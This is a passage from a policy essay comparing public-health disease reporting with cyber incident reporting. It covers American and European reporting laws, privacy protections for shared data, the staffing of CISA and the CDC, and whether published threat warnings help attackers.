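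The hospital example shows that an authority that can withhold money can get almost every organisation to take part, but it also needs records it can check. The furniture maker's server logs could be such records if they survive. Requiring firms to keep logs for a few months after an attack might therefore encourage honest reporting as much as a larger fine would. It would also make sense to fine firms for hiding an attack, but not for suffering one unless they were negligent.

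### South Africa and Omicron

Countries face a similar choice under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Other governments might then close their borders to the country's people or goods. After India reported an outbreak of plague in 1994, estimates of its losses in trade and tourism reached about $2 billion.

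In November 2021, a private laboratory in South Africa noticed that its coronavirus tests were failing to detect one of the virus's genes in a growing number of samples. Scientists sequenced the samples and found a variant with an unusual number of mutations. South Africa reported it to the World Health Organization on 24 November, and two days later the organisation named it Omicron. By then Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. On 29 November, the United States began barring most travellers from eight countries in the region.

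South Africa's foreign ministry objected to the travel bans that followed its report of Omicron, saying that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. A country that did less sequencing could have had as many cases and faced no ban because it hadn't detected the variant. A firm with good monitoring is in the same position as South Africa if customers judge it by the number of incidents it reports.

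The regulations offered little protection, because governments that significantly restrict travel must explain their reasons to the World Health Organization, which may ask them to reconsider but cannot force them to. Britain dropped its restrictions on 15 December and the United States on 31 December, once Omicron was spreading widely in both countries.

South Africa nevertheless reported promptly, and its scientists kept publishing their findings. One case cannot show how governments usually behave. China hid the extent of SARS in early 2003, and *Malware and Disease* attributes some governments' resistance to reporting SARS and H5N1 influenza to fear that others would misuse the information. South Africa could not have kept Omicron secret for long anyway, because Botswana had also detected it and travellers had already carried it abroad. Its scientists also belonged to an international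 network in which sharing sequences quickly was normal and earned them credit. A ransomware victim's security staff seldom get credit for describing the attack.

After SARS, governments changed the International Health Regulations so that the World Health Organization could act on reports from journalists, doctors and other unofficial sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them. A cyber agency could similarly check the leak sites where ransomware groups name victims who refuse to pay, and ask those firms to confirm the attacks. A firm named there has much less to gain from staying silent, because the claim that it was attacked is already public.

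### American law in December 2026

The main protection for voluntary sharing in the United States is the 2015 Act, which shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share threat indicators or defensive measures under its terms. It also exempts the shared information from public records laws. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a post on the law firm blog Wiley Connect, adds that sharing does not waive the confidentiality of a company's dealings with its lawyers. Companies must remove unneeded personal details, under privacy rules that have also been disputed. These protections suit a list of hostile addresses better than a full account of how an intruder got in and what the firm failed to do.

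Congress let the Act lapse on 1 October 2025 and restored it on 12 November. It lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The February extension was retroactive to the first expiry, but a company deciding in October whether to share could not have known this. A further stopgap expires on 11 December 2026.

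Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the protections themselves. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long extension only if it includes a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the past conduct of the agency CISA and has little to do with indicators.

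The lapses were a rough test of how much legal protection matters. In the autumn of 2025, experts cited by The Cipher Brief warned that sharing with the government could fall by as much as 80% without the Act. But Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's ISAC, saw almost no effect among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. A year later, in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance of security vendors, said he had not seen "too much change" either, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

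Both men want Congress to renew the Act, so they had no reason to play down the damage. But they described organisations whose members already had contracts and habits of sharing, and neither gave figures for sharing with the government. The first lapse also lasted only six weeks, and companies could expect a renewal. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) found that sharing continued while companies reassessed the risk. This evidence counts against the 80% forecast for a short lapse, and against using the fears in the 2015 survey to predict what companies do. It does not show what would happen if Congress let the Act expire for good.

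Once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress passed the law after the SolarWinds compromise and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

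The statute sets no fixed fine for failing to report. If CISA suspects that a firm has not reported an attack, it can request information, issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can go to court. In the worked example's terms, F is uncertain and d depends on CISA hearing about the attack from someone else.

Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, companies listed on American stock markets must also publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. Companies do not have to publish technical details that would hinder their response, so the filings describe losses for investors but seldom help other firms defend themselves.

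In November 2023, a month before the SEC's disclosure rule took effect, a ransomware group complained to the agency that MeridianLink, a software company it said it had attacked, had not disclosed the incident. The complaint had no legal basis yet, but it showed how attackers might use a reporting duty to pressure their victims.

### The European stages

The European Union has gone further towards compulsory reporting. NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states had to write into national law by October 2024, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors. They report a significant incident in stages:

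1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, they send an early warning that indicates whether they suspect a crime and whether other countries may be affected.
2. Within 72 hours, they send a first assessment of its severity and effects, with any available threat indicators.
3. Within a month of that second report, they explain the likely cause, the damage and what they have done about it. If the incident is still going on, they send a progress report and finish later.

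Reporting in stages resembles the way Texas doctors report a suspected case before the test result is back. A firm can give a warning before it understands an attack, and the authority can correct the record later. NIS2 also provides all three incentives from the worked example. Reporting does not in itself increase a firm's liability. Large firms in the most important sectors can face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The national authority or response team should reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, giving initial feedback and, if the firm asks, advice on limiting the damage.

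The duty to reply costs governments money, since someone has to be available at the weekend to give useful advice to a hospital or a water company. It is also the closest thing in current law to Biggs's free laboratory. NIS2 covers many sectors, including makers of cars, machinery and electronics, but it would generally not cover, for example, a European furniture maker with 400 employees.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
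|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | Anyone who chooses to share | None | Other firms or federal agencies |
| CIRCIA (rule not yet final) | Certain critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | CISA |
| SEC rule | Listed companies | Four business days after judging an incident material | The public |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | National authority or response team |

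### Whether a legal duty brings in more reports

The best evidence on how compulsory reporting affects the number of reports comes from laws on breaches of personal data. The UK's data protection regulator received about 3,300 reports of such breaches in the year from April 2017. In May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made most of these reports compulsory within 72 hours, and the regulator received about 14,000 over the next 11 months or so. Australia introduced a similar duty in February 2018. In the year from April 2018, its regulator received 964 reports, roughly eight times as many as in the previous 12 months under a voluntary scheme.

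Most of the increase must have come from the new laws and the publicity around them, because breaches did not become four or eight times as common in a year. Neither regulator knew how many breaches had occurred, so the figures don't show what share was reported. The figures also include misaddressed letters and lost paper files, which a firm may find less embarrassing to admit than a ransomware attack.

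Few British firms were penalised after reporting a breach. Of more than 12,000 cases the regulator had closed by May 2019, fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or an improvement plan, and about four-fifths required no action from the organisation. These figures may have reassured other firms, but they also suggest that many firms reported trivial breaches to be safe, which left officials with more to read.

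The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the United States. Several companies used the SEC's new form for incidents they had not judged material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, a senior SEC official, asked them to use a different part of the form for voluntary announcements so that investors could tell which incidents mattered.

Doctors' experience suggests that convenience can matter as much as the law. In Hawaii in 1998, Paul Effler and colleagues compared ordinary paper reports with automatic electronic ones from three large laboratories. The electronic system delivered 2.3 times as many reports, nearly four days earlier on average, even though the legal duty was the same. A cyber agency could seek similar gains by letting security software fill in the technical parts of a form, although someone at the firm would still have to approve sending it.

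### Burden and duplicate reports

Companies' most common complaint about compulsory reporting is that they have to do it several times. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) identified 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements for private organisations. Of these, 48 regulations from 27 agencies require incident reports, and 15 of those apply in financial services. A Homeland Security council had counted 45 such requirements at 22 agencies in 2023, so the problem has not shrunk.

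These figures are counts of rules, not reports, and no single bank is likely to fall under all 15. GAO calls the requirements only "potentially" duplicative. But the industry representatives it interviewed said that agencies define incidents differently, start their reporting deadlines from different moments and ask for different details. Several said that time spent on reports left them less time to deal with the attack. In the first three days, the people who can answer an agency's questions are often also trying to restore the servers.

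CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost them $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 each a year. That average understates the burden on those that report, because most organisations would have nothing to report in a given year and the work would fall on a few of them while they were responding to an incident. Mascellino notes that many of the comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules.

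Public health officials also deliberately collect duplicate reports, from doctors and laboratories. Each doctor or laboratory reports a case once, to one place, and officials match the records. A bank that reports one intrusion to three regulators has to distribute the information itself, which health departments do for doctors.

CISA's answer is to let one report serve several agencies. CIRCIA allows a firm to skip the report to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. Under the draft rule, CISA would make such agreements, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says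 CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Firms will not know how well this works until the rule and the agreements are public.

The European Commission proposed a more centralised solution in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law. A firm would submit its information once, through an entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass it to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. Firms would have to notify data protection regulators only of breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They would still have to work out which laws apply, unless the laws' definitions and thresholds also converge.

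A shared form cannot easily cover the SEC's rule, because companies must disclose incidents to investors publicly, while their reports to CISA are meant to be confidential. In May 2025 five banking groups petitioned the SEC to withdraw the disclosure requirement (cited in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). They argued that early publicity can interfere with the response to an attack and gives criminals another way to extort the company. Withdrawing the requirement would hurt investors, who cannot see confidential reports and would again depend on each company's judgement about when to tell them.

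## Confidentiality, limits on use, and trust in the agency

Companies would probably report attacks more readily if they knew who else could read the reports and what those readers could do with them. The fourth premise is that a centre can protect what it receives and that people have reason to trust it. This is mostly true of American disease surveillance, although health officials collect patients' records without asking their permission.

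### Surveillance without consent

A Texas doctor who reports a child with measles does not need the parents' consent. Schneider and colleagues explain that asking every patient for consent would add to doctors' work and delay reports when officials need them quickly. They see the duty to report as part of a social contract in which patients give up some privacy because their illness endangers others, and officials must keep the records confidential in return.

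The federal health privacy rules, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, restrict what doctors, hospitals and insurers may disclose about a patient. An exception lets them give information to a public health authority that has the legal power to collect it. The rules usually do not bind the health department that receives the record, but state law does, and some states protect records better than others.

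Names usually stay with the local or state officials who need them, as in Gaines County, and this provides much of the protection. Schneider and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to misuse such records on a large scale would have to break into many systems or persuade many separate departments.

Some CDC collections have stronger legal protection. Under section 308(d) of the Public Health Service Act, the CDC can promise to use identifiable information only for the purpose for which it was supplied, unless the person or institution concerned agrees otherwise. The promise covers national HIV data and the hospital infection network. In the network, it protects the names of hospitals as well as patients, which is close to what a company might want when it reports an attack. But hospitals agree to let the CDC pass certain figures to Medicare, which pays them less if they don't report.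 A company might likewise get a firm promise and then find that a regulator or insurer expects the company to waive it.

### The dispute over HIV names

People had far more to fear from a record of HIV than from a record of measles. In the mid-1980s, people whose infection became known could lose a job, a home or health insurance, and about half the states still had laws against sex between men. Doctors already reported AIDS cases by name. Once an HIV test became available in 1985, officials could also list people who felt well and might live with the infection for years. Colorado began requiring that their names be reported that year. Gay rights and civil liberties groups objected that people would avoid the test, and that the lists would be leaked or used for other purposes.

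Health officials wanted the names of people with HIV so that they could offer care, warn partners and avoid counting the same person twice. AIDS figures were a poor guide to current HIV infections because an untreated person typically took about ten years to develop AIDS, and many people never developed it after better drugs became available in 1996.

In 1994 Maryland and Texas tried a compromise in which doctors reported HIV cases using a code instead of a name. The code was made from details such as the patient's date of birth, sex and part of their Social Security number. A CDC evaluation in 1998 found that many codes were incomplete and that officials had trouble following up cases. Texas switched to names, while Maryland defended its system and kept it for several more years. By 2008 every state collected names, partly because Congress had tied some of the money for HIV care to name-based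 counts.

The evidence that reporting patients' names deters people from testing is weak. In 1998 Allyn Nakashima and colleagues compared the number of tests at publicly funded clinics in six states in the year before and the year after each state introduced name reporting. Testing rose in four states and fell in the other two, by about 10% in Louisiana and 2% in Michigan. These totals might not show a fall among the people with the most to lose. Many clinics also still offered anonymous tests, so patients who were afraid of being named could choose those instead.

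The fear of leaks was reasonable. In 1996 someone sent two Florida newspapers a computer disk with the names of nearly 4,000 AIDS patients, copied from a county health department. Some states have also let prosecutors use health department records against people accused of exposing sexual partners to HIV.

States remove names before they send records to the CDC, so the dispute did not leave the CDC with a list of names. According to Schneider and colleagues, state epidemiologists do support routinely sharing some identifying details between states, because otherwise a patient who moves from Ohio to Florida may be counted as two cases. Officials reduce the risk by encrypting the data and replacing identifiers as early as they can.

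A cyber agency could also accept anonymous reports. A company afraid to give its name could still send the attackers' addresses through an ISAC. The agency would learn less than it would from a named report, but more than if the company reported nothing.

### Principles for cyber data

Schneider and colleagues draw on these health practices for cybersecurity. They would tie every decision to collect or share data to a stated security goal, and collect no more detail than that goal requires. They would stop anyone from using the data for reasons unrelated to security against the people or firms it describes. They would publish as much as possible, and let researchers see some of the rest under agreements that limit how they use it.

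The first principle would exclude sharing data to help police prosecute attackers, because their doctrine favours prevention over deterrence. They also doubt that government should have the central role in cybersecurity that it has in public health, because private companies hold much of the data and expertise.

The 2015 Act follows some of these principles. Before sharing a threat indicator, a company must check it and remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual and not directly related to a threat. Regulators may not use shared indicators to punish a company for its lawful activities, but they may draw on them when writing general security rules. Federal agencies must follow privacy guidelines and delete personal information that has no permitted use.

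Critics objected that a company had to remove only the personal information it knew about. Senator Ron Wyden, who called the proposal "a surveillance bill by another name", wanted companies to remove unnecessary personal information as far as feasible. The Senate rejected his amendment by 55 votes to 41.

They also objected to where the information would go. The Department of Homeland Security automatically passes indicators to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and to the Director of National Intelligence, so they can reach the FBI, part of Justice, and the NSA, part of Defense. In July 2015 Homeland Security's deputy secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, warned that the Senate bill could "sweep away important privacy protections". Sedenberg and Dempsey trace some of Washington's enthusiasm for sharing to the idea, popular after the attacks of September 2001,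 that agencies had failed to piece together the information they held. Supporters of that idea would see wide distribution as the purpose of the law.

The government may also use the information it receives for purposes other than computer security, including preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting identity fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Most people would support each of these purposes, but together they go well beyond what a health department may do with a measles report.

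Techdirt's *There Is A 'Right Way' To Do Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, written about an earlier bill, shows how a permitted purpose can expand. It quotes a government lawyer who wanted to be able to use wiretap evidence of tax evasion or rape to make a suspect cooperate. The article warns that a future official might pressure hackers or security testers in the same way and call it a "cybersecurity purpose". The 2015 Act limits this risk by naming the other crimes it covers, but it also allows any use for a cybersecurity purpose.

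### Why defenders need the police and intelligence agencies

Attackers are people, often abroad, and a civilian statistical office can't arrest them or seize their servers. The FBI could give decryption keys to victims of the Hive ransomware group only because it had broken into the group's network. Intelligence agencies may see a foreign group preparing an attack before any victim notices. Health officials also work with the police when they suspect someone has spread a disease on purpose, as they did after the anthrax letters of 2001.

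The Hive operation is a problem for the doctrine's distinction between prevention and prosecution, because the same investigation served both purposes. A complete ban on sharing information with the police would have left some of Hive's victims without decryption keys.

A narrower rule would answer much of the critics' objection. The police could use the furniture maker's report to pursue the people who attacked it, but not to investigate the firm's taxes or an employee whose messages were in the logs. The rule would be harder to enforce once several agencies had copies. Homeland Security has both an intelligence office and a civilian cyber staff, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2015 that some commentators found the department's overlapping powers confusing.

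### Personal details in network data

A measles report has a fixed set of fields, and it remains useful after an official deletes the name and address. Computer logs record whatever people did, such as the sites they visited, the people they wrote to and the times they logged in. Schneider and colleagues conclude that it is harder to predict what such data will reveal.

Suppose the furniture maker's intruders had got in by email instead. They took over the account of someone at a timber supplier, replied to a real conversation about a late delivery, and attached a malicious file.

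| Evidence | Why other firms want it | Whom it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the file | To block it | Usually nobody |
| Sender's address | To find similar messages | The supplier's employee |
| Text of the email | To recognise the trick | Both firms and their staff |
| Record of network connections | To see where the intruders went | Everyone who used the network |

The sender's address identifies an innocent person and is also the indicator. Removing it would protect the supplier's employee but leave other firms with nothing to search for. The fingerprint doesn't have this problem, so the Act's privacy rules work best for the simplest kinds of data.

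Replacing an address with a code may not hide it either. The older and still common type of internet address has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If a company disguises addresses with a public formula, anyone can apply the formula to every possible address and see which one produces a given code. A computer that tests a million addresses a second would finish in about 72 minutes. A secret key would prevent this, but another firm would need the key to check whether the same address had contacted it.

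People can also be identified from records of what they do. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. The New York Times identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Similarly, a report about an unnamed hospital group with 12 sites in one state may fit only one company.

### Sending questions to the data

Schneider and colleagues suggest that government could analyse data where it is held, so that no single body has a complete view. A centre might ask 500 firms how many of their machines had contacted a certain address in the past month. Each firm would search its own logs and send back the number. The CDC already uses a similar method to study vaccine safety. In its Vaccine Safety Datalink, about a dozen health care organisations keep their patients' records and run programs that researchers send them.

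This method would leave less for an intruder to steal from the centre. In January 2024 attackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the attackers had copied the data, but it warned the plants that this was possible. Firms could also refuse to answer questions unrelated to security, which they cannot do once the government has their logs.

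Totals can still reveal whether a particular firm was attacked. If 41 manufacturers in a state report an attack, and 40 do when the centre leaves out firms with more than 350 employees, anyone who knows that the state has only one larger manufacturer can tell that it was attacked. Statisticians can prevent this by adding a random number to each total. In one common method, the typical error is √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε at 0.5, the error is about 3, which hardly matters in a count of 400 but makes it impossible to be sure whether the true number is zero or two.

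This would suit a statistical office much better than investigators looking for the first few victims of a new attack. The investigators also have to know what to ask. Nobody could have sent out a question about the SolarWinds update before FireEye found the tampering. An attacker who is reading a firm's messages could also learn from the questions what the investigators know.

Matching insurers' records with police files is also harder if the centre never sees the names, but cryptographic methods can compare two lists without revealing entries that appear on only one.

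The furniture maker's two IT staff would struggle to answer frequent questions, and its old logs may be gone. Cloud providers and security vendors could answer on behalf of thousands of customers. The method is therefore most practical where a few large companies hold the data, though customers would still have to trust those companies.

### Staffing and leadership at the CDC and CISA

Recent events at the two agencies help show whether trust comes from the law or from an agency's reputation. The CDC lost 30% of its 12,705 civil servants between March 2025 and May 2026, according to a union-backed analysis described in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. That loss includes 271 employees who were on paid leave and barred from their normal work. Staff have heard since March 2026 that a hiring plan was coming, as Heckman (2026) reported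 in *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*.

The White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, less than a month after she took office, in a dispute over vaccine policy. Several senior officials resigned in protest. The current director, Erica Schwartz, acknowledged in November 2026 that employees' trust was at an "all-time low", according to Heckman's *CDC director acknowledges employee trust is at an ‘all-time low’* (2026). Jennifer Shuford, who had led the Texas health department during the measles outbreak, left the CDC that month after less than a year there. NPR's *CDC deputy director resigns as the agency faces mounting criticism* (2026) notes that President Trump had appointed her to help steady the agency.

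The effect on surveillance is less clear. AP's *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) reports that programmes on Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention have money from Congress but too few staff to function. None of these tracks infections. CDC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* lists infectious disease surveillance among the agency's core duties and says that the agency sent three teams to Texas during the measles outbreak, though the document is also a request for money.

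Doctors in Texas must still report measles to the state, regardless of their opinion of the CDC. In 2025, several groups of states began issuing their own vaccine advice because they no longer relied on the CDC's. They objected to the agency's recommendations rather than to how it kept their data, and a state can reject those recommendations while continuing to send the agency data.

Patients may not distinguish disease surveillance from other government collection of personal data. In June 2025 the CDC's parent department gave immigration officials personal data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The data did not come from disease surveillance, and a group of states sued to stop the practice. But an immigrant with measles might reasonably hesitate to give a health worker a list of household members.

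CISA lost a similar share of its workforce, nearly 1,000 people or almost a third, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator that the agency had become less responsive. By September 2026, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but the administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 more positions.

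*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reports that when officials were planning the cuts in April 2025, the White House was still angry about what it saw as CISA's part in suppressing conservative views. The cuts did not follow any misuse of companies' reports. An agency can thus lose political support over its work on election misinformation and have fewer people to help a hospital with ransomware. This is a good reason to keep a reporting centre away from politically contested work.

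CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Madhu Gottumukkala, an acting director, lost the post in February 2026 after a series of scandals, including a Politico report that January that he had uploaded sensitive contract documents to a public version of ChatGPT. The story is unlikely to reassure a company about to send CISA an incident report, although the documents he uploaded were not such reports.

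Michael LoSapio, the current nominee to lead CISA, declined at his hearing to call the events of 6 January 2021 at the Capitol an "attack" and would not say who won the popular vote in 2020, according to AP's *Trump nominee to lead election security agency* (2026). A Democratic and a Republican senator then planned to hold up his confirmation (DiMolfetta, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, 2026).

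The administration also ended a council through which companies in different sectors had worked with the government on security. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, quotes Congressman Bennie Thompson, who wants to make sure the council's replacement is "eventually up and running". Thompson is due to chair the House committee that oversees CISA when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

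### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board earned cooperation even though it could only advise and had no legal power to compel anyone to give evidence. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work the following year with members from government and industry. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

Its best-known report, from 2024, covered an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read email accounts that Microsoft hosted for the US government. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of security failures at Microsoft. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) recounts that the company's president accepted responsibility for every issue in the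 report. A voluntary body could therefore get a powerful company to cooperate and still criticise it in public. But some of the board's members worked for companies that competed with those it might investigate, and it never reviewed the SolarWinds compromise, although Biden had ordered it to start there.

On 20 January 2025, a memo from the acting homeland security secretary ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees. According to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*, the memo did not name the review board but applied to its members. They were then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that one former member expected any successors to have to start again, and that another said it had taken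 a few years to settle how to run an investigation.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had worked with the department's privacy committee, called the dismissals political in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). After further outages at Microsoft, a major bank and two federal agencies in November 2026, Rosenzweig complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026) that there was still no independent body to investigate them. That month members of both parties proposed a new board to review cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

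A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish than one created by a president, but its members might still be dismissed. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, and gave its members six-year terms. The administration dismissed its Democratic members in early 2025, leaving too few members to issue a board report. The dismissals also weakened scrutiny of some of the intelligence agencies that may receive indicators under the 2015 Act.

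Reputation seems to matter most to organisations that already share. Many ISAC members kept sharing when the 2015 Act lapsed because they knew the people receiving their reports. A newcomer like the furniture maker has no such relationship and has to rely on the law. Neither the relationship nor the law gives much protection if new officials want to use old reports differently.

Holding less data would protect companies even then. The CDC cannot hand over a national list of measles patients because the states never gave it one. Similarly, an ISAC or incident response company could keep a victim's name to itself and send CISA a technical account of the attack with a case number. CISA could send the victim questions through that organization. This would slow an urgent investigation and make duplicate reports harder to spot, so it would suit voluntary reports better than reports of an attack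 on a power company. CIRCIA instead requires the report to identify the victim.

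## When attackers can read the warnings

Removing a victim's name from a report protects the victim, but attackers can still use the rest. The fifth premise is that wide sharing helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The CDC can update its measles count on a public website every week without helping the virus, but the criminals who encrypted the furniture maker's files can read everything CISA publishes and may be able to buy a commercial threat feed under a false name.

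Attackers who read a warning can stop using the addresses and programs it lists. They can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack machines whose owners have not installed it. Spies inside a network can learn that investigators have noticed them and hide more carefully. Criminals can also look for the kinds of victims a warning describes as badly protected.

### Adaptation in germs and in attackers

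Schneider and colleagues reply that pathogens adapt too. Bacteria become resistant to overprescribed antibiotics, and diseases spread faster as people crowd into cities. Once someone has written malware, it spreads as mindlessly as a germ. They also argue that prevention works whatever the motive. A condom protects against HIV even if a partner exposes someone to it deliberately, and a patch stops an automated attack kit no matter who bought the kit.

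The comparison with evolution misses part of the objection. Attackers can respond to a published warning before any defender has acted on it. Bacteria become resistant because patients take an antibiotic, and publishing the drug's formula has no effect on them. Unlike viruses, attackers can also plan ahead. A spy agency, for example, may keep an unknown software flaw in reserve for years.

Later in the same paper, Schneider and colleagues concede that information about vulnerabilities can help attackers, while information about a disease is unlikely to make an epidemic worse. Countries will therefore need rules for exchanging cyber information that they have not needed for health data.

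Their argument about prevention is stronger. Once a firm has installed a patch, attackers can't use the flaw there, however long they study it. Some login methods are similarly robust. A hardware security key is a small device that responds only to the genuine website, so a user can't be tricked into giving its secret to a fake one. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring such keys in early 2017. Attackers know how the keys work but still have to bypass them, for example by phoning the help desk and pretending to be an employee who has lost one.

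### Indicators that expire

Threat indicators depend much more on secrecy than disease warnings do. Changing one character in a program gives it a different fingerprint, and a new server costs a few dollars a month. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker. Fingerprints came at the bottom, followed by internet addresses and domain names. Tools and working methods came at the top because attackers have to write new software or retrain to replace them.

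Many indicators are useful only briefly, even without publicity. Verizon reported in 2015 that 75% of the attacks in one dataset reached a second victim within a day of the first, and more than 40% did so within an hour. In 2020 Adam Oest and colleagues found that the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its first victim's visit to its last. An advisory that arrives weeks later, like the one sent to the second furniture maker, would do little to block such attacks.

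An old indicator can still help a firm find a past intrusion, because attackers can stop using an address but cannot remove it from logs they don't control.

Publishing indicators can also slow attackers down and give their victims some time. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant exposed a hacking unit of the Chinese army and released more than 3,000 indicators. The hackers withdrew their tools from victims' networks, then came back using new servers. Three months after the release, Mandiant estimated that they were working at 60% to 70% of their earlier level.

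The timing of a warning matters most while intruders are still inside a network. Investigators often say nothing until they have identified every machine the intruders control, because an intruder who sees one machine cleaned may install new tools on another. A health department has no comparable reason to delay telling people about measles.

A warning may also point criminals towards weak targets. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over equipment at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA's alert named the manufacturer and told other utilities to stop using the default password, "1111". Any criminal who read the alert learned what equipment to look for and which password to try. But hackers were already using the password, so withholding the alert would mainly have left other utilities uninformed.

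### Deliberate disease and dangerous research

Public health officials sometimes have to worry that attackers will read what they publish. Since 2003 the US government's BioWatch programme has run air samplers in large cities to detect a biological attack. It does not publish the samplers' exact locations, because an attacker could use them to avoid detection. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2019 that the programme had kept sensitive data, including the locations of some samplers, on an insecure website for more than a decade.

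Publishing dangerous research raises a problem closer to that of disclosing software flaws. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US advisory board asked journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials considered giving the full papers only to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but could not agree on a workable way to do it.

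Flu specialists argued that laboratories needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in birds or people. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, and both papers appeared in full within a few months. The case shows how hard it is to set up restricted access after a discovery, when nobody has already agreed who should have it.

In 2013, California scientists described a new form of botulinum toxin in a journal but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin would work against it. The CDC later found in tests that one did, and the sequence became public. Software researchers often do the same, announcing a flaw in general terms and giving the details once there is a fix.

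Neither case involved ordinary surveillance data, such as case counts and annual rates, which give attackers little to use. The fifth premise is therefore much harder to meet for a clearinghouse that handles unpatched flaws than for a statistical office.

### How much time a warning buys

A weekly report is often fast enough for measles, because most people develop a rash one to three weeks after exposure. The Slammer worm, which began spreading on 25 January 2003, infected at least 75,000 machines, and within ten minutes it had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. The worm slowed because its own traffic clogged the network.

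No alert sent on the morning Slammer spread could have helped. The useful warning had come six months earlier, when Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. David Litchfield, who had found the flaw, then showed working attack code at a security conference, and later said the worm's author appeared to have used it as a template. Slammer therefore supports the objection, since an attacker apparently learned from a published demonstration, but also the reply, since owners who installed the patch were safe.

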